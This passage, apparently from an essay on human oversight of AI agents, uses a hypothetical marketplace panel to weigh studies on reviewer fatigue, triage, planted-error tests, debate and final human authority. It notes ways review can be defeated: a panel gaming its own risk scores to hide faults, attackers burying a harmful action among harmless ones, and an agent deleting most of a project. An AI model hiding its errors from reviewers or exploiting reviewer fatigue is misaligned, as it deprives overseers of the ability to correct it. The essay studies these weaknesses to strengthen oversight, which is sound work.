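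The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible, and the strategy may be sensible for work that a user can undo, but it does not help if the first harmful step is irreversible.

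The most direct test of attention is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

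The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% fits the research on fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful to begin with. The testers also had little to lose in an artificial environment, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own files. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 17% is a very low refusal rate near the start of a session, and fatigue from earlier requests can hardly explain it.

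The earlier inspection figures assumed that supervisors recognise 80% of the faults they see. If they recognised only 13.6%, supervisors inspecting 1% of rulings would find the first fault after an average of about 735 faulty rulings instead of 125. The supervisors are trained and the testers' task was different, so the figure of 735 illustrates the risk but does not predict how supervisors would perform.

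### Approvals behind damaged files

Poor review has contributed to real losses. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and flaws not yet exploited. User approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. The two groups overlap.

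The problem with the 31 uninformative requests is missing information rather than fatigue. A request might show the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" while the harmful instructions are inside the script. A user could not learn from that request what the command would do, however long they studied it. A marketplace supervisor who sees only the panel's ruling, without the contract or the delivery log, would have the same difficulty.

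People can also respond to restrictive controls by removing them. One user switched off deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Because Zhong and colleagues studied reports of trouble, they cannot say how often automatic approval ends badly. Millions of people use these agents, and sessions that go well produce no report.

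### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Permission requests interrupt a person who is trying to do something else. Code review is closer to the supervisors' job, because examining colleagues' changes is part of a developer's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company before and after its chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

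The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer approached the target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, based on the company's own labels. Pull request volume had reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had reached only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

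The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table combines these percentages with the growth in volume to give approximate figures for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| Human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
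| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more pull requests than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and almost everything beyond it was approved without comment or got no human review.

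Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not prove that they stopped paying attention. Quality did not visibly collapse either. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or the damage may take longer to appear.

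Pull requests labelled as AI-written also attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers evidently did not approve all of them without scrutiny. The company kept up by letting more work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the study it began to let AI approve some changes on its own.

These results come from one company that welcomed AI and put no limit on spending for it, so others may see smaller effects. The company also counted merged pull requests as success. That count rises when reviewers hurry, and anyone watching it alone would have missed that the share of changes with a human comment had almost halved.

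### A model in which more review makes a system less safe

The escalation rate is the share of decisions sent to a human for review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to show how raising this rate could make a system less safe.

Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled each as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. An AI guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges the nth action correctly is

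r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer always gets the first 25 actions right. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action and never recovers, reaching 60% at the 45th action and its floor of 20% at the 65th.

When the guard's threshold for escalating actions is high, dangerous ones go through without review. A low threshold fills the reviewer's queue with harmless actions, and the reviewer is tired by the time dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting lies between the two.

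| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. No person reviewed actions in the simulation, and the result follows from the formula, as Turan states. A study of real reviewers would be needed to establish how fast reliability falls and how much a break restores it. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with Turan's result, but it also suggests that the formula overestimates how reliable fresh reviewers are, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

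The 64% and 72% are also specific to Turan's set of actions. He chose hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or refusal. In the marketplace, where nearly all rulings are presumably sound, most escalations would use up attention on rulings that did not need it, so the safest rate could be much lower.

In the model, escalating one more harmless action makes the reviewer less reliable only on the actions that come afterwards. If the reviewer read the riskiest actions first, adding routine ones at the end would not make those decisions less reliable. The argument against escalating everything is therefore strongest where reviewers must take cases as they arrive, or where the guard cannot tell risky cases from routine ones. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one harmful action with many harmless ones.

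### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known allegation of mass sign-off comes from a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on PxDx, software that the US health insurer Cigna used to review claims. PxDx was much simpler than an AI agent. It checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the procedure acceptable. If it was not, a company doctor had to sign the denial, because many states require a medical review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

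Internal documents indicated that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

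Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as software that matches codes after treatment, not as AI or an algorithm. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the company automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims.

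Patients have sued Cigna, and the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions. The patients argue that the doctors' sign-off was rubber-stamping. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could rely on policies Cigna had already based on medical evidence. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let two others continue. In August 2026 both sides were still gathering evidence, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and no court had decided whether the review was adequate.

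Cigna's defence is partly reasonable if the only question was whether two codes matched. Software checks that more reliably than a tired doctor, and a doctor adds little by checking it again. But the doctor's signature then adds little too, and a patient reading the denial letter would take it for a medical judgement. The marketplace would mislead its users in the same way if supervisors signed rulings after spending 43 seconds on each.

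### Reading a low refusal rate

Since Cigna's doctors were approving denials, the useful measure of their independence is how often they disagreed with the software. For the supervisors, it is how often they refuse a ruling from the panel. A refusal rate close to zero may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but careful reviewers would also have a low rate if few rulings were faulty. If 1% of the panel's rulings are faulty, for example, a perfect reviewer refuses only that 1%.

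Two reviewers with the same refusal rate can also differ greatly in how many faulty rulings they catch. Suppose each is given 1,000 rulings, 20 of them faulty, and refuses 20, a rate of 2%. The first reads carefully, and 16 of the refusals are correct. The second refuses rulings at random to look busy and will probably catch none of the faulty ones.

Anthropic's own figures show that approval rates vary with what users are asked to approve. Users who refused 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they were evidently willing to refuse the agent. A plan gives its reader more to disagree with, including matters of taste, while most permission requests concern routine commands. The 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful review. The experiment with the dangerous command is stronger evidence that review is not careful,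 because refusal was known to be the right answer and 86.4% of testers still approved.

Many rulings have no agreed right answer, so a supervisor's refusal rate cannot be compared with a correct one. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Two honest human supervisors could differ as widely over which rulings to refuse.

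A falling rate is just as ambiguous. The panel may have improved or learned to hide its faults, as with the council's response to vetoes, or the supervisors may have stopped reading.

Nobody can weigh the evidence in a dispute in 1.2 seconds, so a decision made that quickly shows inadequate review, whatever the refusal rate. A longer time does not prove that the evidence was weighed, because a supervisor may leave a file open for 20 minutes and then approve it unread.

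Appeals are another check, but only a partial one. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, a member of Congress cited figures showing that about 80% of contested denials were overturned. Those figures did not cover PxDx claims, and people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal. If 5% of patients appealed and 80% of them won, appeals would overturn 4% of the denials and leave 95% without a second review.

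## Methods for keeping human review effective at high volume

If the marketplace's supervisors spend 20 minutes on each review, they can check at most 360 of the panel's 10,000 daily rulings. The remedies are to choose those 360 more carefully, keep the supervisors alert, give them help, or let one review cover many rulings.

### Sending only some cases to humans

Triage sends a ruling to a supervisor only if it looks risky enough. Software estimates the probability p that a ruling is faulty, and a review is worthwhile when

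p × r × L > c

Here r is the chance that the supervisor recognises the fault, L is the loss the fault would cause, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $20 and supervisors recognise 80% of faults. If a fault costs $400, they should review every ruling with p above 6.25%. If a fault costs $4,000, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. When these thresholds select more than 360 rulings a day, the marketplace has to hire more supervisors or raise the thresholds and let more faults through.

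In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested triage at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI system judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate 50 times, searching the web each time. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common answer. Small groups of people decided by vote on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower.

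| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People | 80.6% |
| The AI system | 87.7% |
| The AI system, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the system had found | 91.3% |

Triage worked because the system's confidence was informative. On the 280 sentences, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people reached 71.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

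*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on harder and more varied tasks, found almost no gain. It combined GPT-5-mini's answers with those of more than 420 people without special expertise. Triage raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limited how much any triage could help. On deception-detection tasks, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

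The deception result matters most if the agents under review do the triage. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 rulings are faulty, and supervisors recognise 80% of the faulty rulings they read. If triage puts half of the faulty rulings among the 360 that supervisors read, they catch 40. If the risk scores are no better than chance, the 360 contain three or four faulty rulings and supervisors catch about three. A panel that set its own scores and wanted to hide its faults could keep all of its faulty rulings out of the 360. The scores should therefore come from software the panel cannot influence, and use facts it cannot easily change, such as the amount at stake. Supervisors also need to read a random sample of unflagged rulings to learn what the triage misses.

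A very low escalation threshold also helps an attacker who hides a harmful action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer. An attacker who sent 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting the harmful one approved. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer kept catching the harmful action until the attacker sent about 100 harmless ones.

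### Planting errors to test attention

Supervisors could test their own attention by mixing rulings with known faults into their work. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that the image was fake. Otherwise, it tells the screener they missed it. The marketplace could similarly alter a copy of a real ruling so that it contradicts the delivery log, and make sure the altered copy never takes effect.

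Suppose the supervisors catch 70 of 100 planted errors. Another 100 errors would give a slightly different count, so their true catch rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 78%. Using 400 planted errors would narrow it to 65 to 74%. The sample is also too small to judge individual supervisors. If each of the twenty sees five planted errors, someone who catches four could have a true rate anywhere from 38 to 96%.

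Planting 18 errors a day among the 360 rulings would use six of the supervisors' 120 hours and produce 100 tests in under six days. It could also improve their attention by making errors less rare. In the packed-bag experiments mentioned earlier, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

The catch rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there routinely saw projected images of threats. Those attempts tested body scanners and searches as well as X-rays, so the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. But a supervisor who catches every altered date could still miss a ruling that harms outsiders. People outside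 the supervisors' team should design some of the planted errors and base others on faults found through appeals. The panel should not help write them, because it would learn which faults the supervisors look for.

### Rotation, separate roles and practice without AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills and attention that oversight needs. They propose rotating reviewers between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI, and nobody who benefits from an approval would be responsible for giving it. This is a position paper with no tests of its own, but several of the ideas come from older research.

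Rotating people between monitoring and manual work has experimental support. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people watch an automated engine monitor in a flight simulator while doing other tasks. At first, everyone detected few of its failures. Those who then ran the monitor by hand for ten minutes detected significantly more failures after it became automatic again. The marketplace's supervisors could decide a few disputes a day from the files alone. The 24 daily disputes that test the standby procedure would also serve this purpose.

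There is more evidence that reviewers may lose skill when they use AI than that regular practice without it prevents the loss. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and nobody tested whether regular unassisted work would have prevented the fall.

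Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a separation of roles in pollution auditing in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and a central fund paid them, auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The new arrangement also included spot checks on the auditors, so separation may not explain the whole improvement. For the marketplace, the result suggests that managers whose pay depends on the number of settled disputes shouldn't set the supervisors' targets or pay.

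Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs in 2021 and found they reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing an explanation alone, though participants liked the most effective designs least. Two of the proposals are new and untested. One would track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake. The other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

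### Help from another AI system

Supervisors cannot read all 10,000 case files, but a second AI system could, and it could summarise or criticise each ruling. A criticism such as "the log shows delivery at 23:40 in the buyer's time zone" directs the supervisor to one line of a long file. If the supervisor checks that line, the system has saved time without making the decision.

The information an AI assistant shows reviewers affects how well they judge. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help for people judging the sentences where their AI system was least confident. The table compares two of these kinds of help with unassisted judgment.

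| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI system was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the system's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict made them follow it in both cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also warns that reviewers who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may come to defer to the assistant every time. In a later round with more practised raters, evidence alone made no detectable difference, and adding the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

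An assistant trained on text similar to the panel's may repeat the panel's mistakes, as with summaries of the council's rules. Suppose the panel makes 100 faulty rulings and the assistant detects 80% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, 20 faults remain. If 60 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the assistant misses all 60 and another 8 of the remaining 40, leaving 68. Xu and colleagues mention shared blind spots as a risk but did not test for them. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested for them in 2025 across more than 350 language models. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

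Using a different company's model may reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. A supervisor who relies on the assistant's summary also cannot tell what it left out. Asking questions helps only partly because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, each answer can influence the next question. The supervisor has to trust the assistant unless somebody checks it, for example by comparing a random sample of its summaries with the full files and testing whether it reports planted errors.

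### Can assistance help people judge what they cannot check?

The hardest rulings for supervisors to review are those they could not assess even with plenty of time, such as rulings in disputes over whether specialised software works as promised. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results on whether AI help lets people judge such questions better.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which participants were told that an AI model was usually, but not always, right. In one study, participants discussed difficult questions with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the incorrect ones.

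Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. They had mostly learned to agree with the model, since they improved by 17 points when it was right and had no significant gain when it was wrong.

Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones can help if people find each part easier to judge than the whole, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues. Xu and colleagues found large gains on questions about long texts, but none on detecting deception. When asked to break up a conversation in which an AI system might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about the topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the system was deceiving its user. An assistant that divided a marketplace dispute into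 questions about dates and prices could similarly leave out whether the two parties were colluding.

The most encouraging result comes from debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the AI systems' arguments, then chose again.

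| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser, assigned to either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted without discussion | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion after the debate added nothing, while independent votes did better. The format may matter, since Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a much shorter debate in which people saw one argument for each side. The marketplace's supervisors could cover only 120 rulings a day if three of them voted on each after 20 minutes of reading, so the marketplace would have to reserve this method for its most important cases.

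Replacing the human judges with AI models would remove that limit, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. After debate, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of one model discussed their answers, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one. The reverse was true in groups of different models.

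These results may also get worse as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best, but success fell in every game as the system under oversight became stronger than its overseer. A method that works with today's panel therefore needs retesting whenever the marketplace upgrades the panel's model.

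### Reviewing rules and statistics

Supervisors can save more time by reviewing how the panel decides each type of dispute instead of reading individual rulings. If 100 recurring questions account for most of a day's disputes, supervisors could spend an hour on each and stay within the 120 hours they have that day. The bank described earlier saves its fraud analysts' time the same way.

Courts have accepted this approach within limits. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court let the government use a published table to decide whether suitable jobs existed for people claiming disability benefits, instead of settling that question at every hearing. The government still had to assess each claimant's own abilities, and claimants could argue that the table did not fit their case. The marketplace's supervisors could similarly settle once what "delivered by Friday" means across time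 zones, and a seller could still show that its contract used different words.

Statistics can reveal patterns that no single ruling shows, but an average can also hide errors that affect a small group. Suppose an agent-run panel decides 10,000 disputes a day, and in 100 of them the seller's evidence is in Portuguese. If mistranslation makes those sellers lose 80% of their disputes instead of 50%, the panel makes 30 unjust rulings a day. Yet the share of all disputes that sellers lose rises only from 50% to 50.3%, well within its normal daily variation. Supervisors would see the problem at once if they broke the results down by language, but they would have to think of doing that first.

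Opposite errors can cancel out. If the panel wrongly rules for 200 buyers and 200 sellers, the totals look the same as if it had made no mistakes. Statistics also cannot detect an error against a seller whose circumstances are unique, because that seller belongs to no large group. Reviewing rules therefore works best for repeated questions, with appeals and random case reviews for the people it misses.

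### What a body could publish

An agent-run body could publish measures of its human review beyond a count of signatures. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It requires online platforms to report how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints, how long complaints typically took to resolve, and the likely error rate of their automated tools, but it doesn't require them to test their human reviewers with planted errors.

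| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case, by type of case | Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| Catch rate on planted errors, with its margin of error | The rate falls late in shifts or after busy weeks | The planted errors may be too easy |
| Reversals of approved rulings, after appeals and random checks | Random checks reverse many rulings that nobody appealed | A difficult appeals process keeps the number low |
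| Refusals that changed an outcome | Refusals are common but rarely change the result | A more accurate panel leaves fewer rulings to refuse |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge individuals. Publishing averages for the whole team would limit this problem. They also warn that people may work towards a measure once it becomes a target, so an outside auditor should run the planted tests and random checks.

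Together, these measures can be used to estimate how many faulty rulings supervisors approve. Suppose that in one month supervisors refuse 378 real rulings, each refusal changes the outcome, and a second reviewer agrees with all of them. If supervisors catch 70% of faults, they saw about 540 faulty rulings and approved 162 of them. The number wrongly approved would be 252 at a catch rate of 60% and about 107 at 78%. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones. It also covers only the rulings supervisors read, so the body would have to publish a separate estimate, based on random checks, for the more than 9,600 rulings a day that took effect without review.

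## Whether final human authority is worth its costs

Triage, planted errors and debates all cost money, and reviewers who use them still approve some faulty rulings. The marketplace could save that money by making the agents' decisions final. It would first have to separate two powers that its supervisors now hold: the power to review individual rulings, which is expensive to use, and the power to change the rules, stop the panel or replace it, which costs much less. Many arguments about human authority apply to only one of these powers.

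### Reasons to keep it

If the panel wrongly expels a seller, the seller needs someone who can explain the decision, correct it and suffer some consequence for it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of central bank officials, who are unelected but publish minutes, justify themselves to legislators and can lose their posts. A panel of agents can publish its reasons, but replacing its model punishes nobody.

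A critic could answer that the marketplace's owners can pay for the panel's mistakes without anyone reviewing its rulings, just as a carmaker pays for faulty brakes. That works when money can repair the loss. But owners who answer for the panel need the power to correct it, which is a stronger argument for human control of the panel as a whole than for human approval of every ruling.

Another argument concerns power that people cannot contest. The philosopher Philip Pettit considers people free only when nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. A servant whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. By this standard, a panel that nobody can overrule dominates the sellers even if all its rulings are fair. A seller whose customers all buy on the marketplace has nowhere else to go, which weakens the reply that sellers agreed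 to the panel and may leave. Pettit's standard also applies to human supervisors, so giving them final authority satisfies it only if sellers can challenge them too.

Rost argues that such challenges depend on those who govern and those they govern having roughly equal minds. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. If overseers cannot follow an agent's reasoning or judge its results, explanation, questioning and sanctions fail together. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited mandate against six conditions for acceptable government and finds that it fails at least four for structural reasons.

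Rost took the conditions from democratic theory, so a critic could say they guarantee this verdict. Rost replies that they produce mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the test can distinguish between institutions, but they will not persuade someone who cares only about good outcomes. Even that person needs an independent way to tell whether the outcomes are good, and Rost's superintelligence could shape the measures people use to judge it. Today's agents are far less capable, and for them the argument supports limiting an agent-run body to subjects where humans can check the results.

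Another reason for human authority is that nobody can yet verify what an AI agent is trying to do. According to Rost, researchers can pick out individual features inside large models but cannot explain the models' decisions. A human judge's aims can't be verified either, but a judge has a reputation to lose and decides only a small share of cases, while one model with a hidden aim could decide all 10,000 of the marketplace's daily disputes. This reason would weaken if researchers learned to verify agents' aims.

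Lost authority may also be hard to regain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. They point to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work, voters and consumers could keep their formal rights but lose the leverage that makes institutions respond to them. Humans could lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing power.

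This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, and nobody has measured the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that mandatory oversight can last. Oversight reduces the value that AI could produce, and the greater the loss, the more companies gain by evading it. If a rival marketplace dismissed its supervisors and cut its fees, businesses might move there. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps and to need international coordination.

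### Do humans make the decisions worse?

A human with the last word can replace a correct ruling with a wrong one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, humans made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

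Teams of people and AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people managed 55%. People who saw the system's answers reached 69%, which was worse than the system alone. On photographs of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

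Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

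Supervisors who decide every dispute could therefore lower accuracy once the panel is better than they are. The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, although the division may not have caused the improvement. Supervisors might, for instance, check whether both parties had a chance to respond while the panel checks delivery times. The marketplace also has to find out whether the panel is better, which is hard when many rulings have no agreed right answer.

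### Money, delay and lives

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) gives one of the few published figures on the cost of oversight. For an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the costs that vary with use, and fees for running the AI model make up 20–25%. For agents that sign up new customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10–20% of cases. McKinsey does not show how it reached these figures.

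Human oversight can make up a large share of running costs and still be a small amount of money. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. Paying for oversight reduces the saving from automation in this example, but most of it remains.

Human intervention can be deadly when there are only seconds to act. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning system instructed one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew descended as their own system instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. Under international rules, pilots now follow the system if its instructions conflict with the controller's.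 People wrote those rules and can change them, so they still control when the system takes priority, though they no longer make the decision in the moment.

### Blame and false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. For example, American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

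Green argues that an overseer with little power also shields the people who chose the system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies that produced the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, calls a person in the investigators' position a "moral crumple zone". Like the front of a car, this person absorbs the impact, but they protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

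A marketplace supervisor who signs a ruinous ruling after 43 seconds could end up in the same position. The marketplace could reduce this risk by letting supervisors refuse cases they have no time to read and holding the managers who set the workload responsible for missed faults. A supervisor who could halt the panel without risking their job would have power in proportion to the blame they face.

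Green also objects that a human signature makes a poor system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, it has to be reliable enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was that reliable.

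These objections are much stronger against human sign-off on individual rulings than against final human authority. Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, and his alternative gives people more control over the system as a whole. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

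### Abuse by the humans in charge

A supervisor could reverse rulings against a friend's company or suspend a competitor during its busiest week. Emergency powers are especially easy to abuse. Rost describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months in a crisis, and how twentieth-century emergency powers often outgrew their original limits. AI could make such abuse easier. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human police and officials can refuse an order, a check that a state would lose if it automated their work.

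A panel that could refuse the supervisors' orders might prevent some abuse, but nobody could correct the panel when it was wrong. Constraining the supervisors would be safer. The marketplace could require several signatures for drastic steps, as blockchain projects do, publish every reversal with its reasons, and let sellers take the supervisors to court. These checks would slow down honest supervisors too.

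### A right to a human decision

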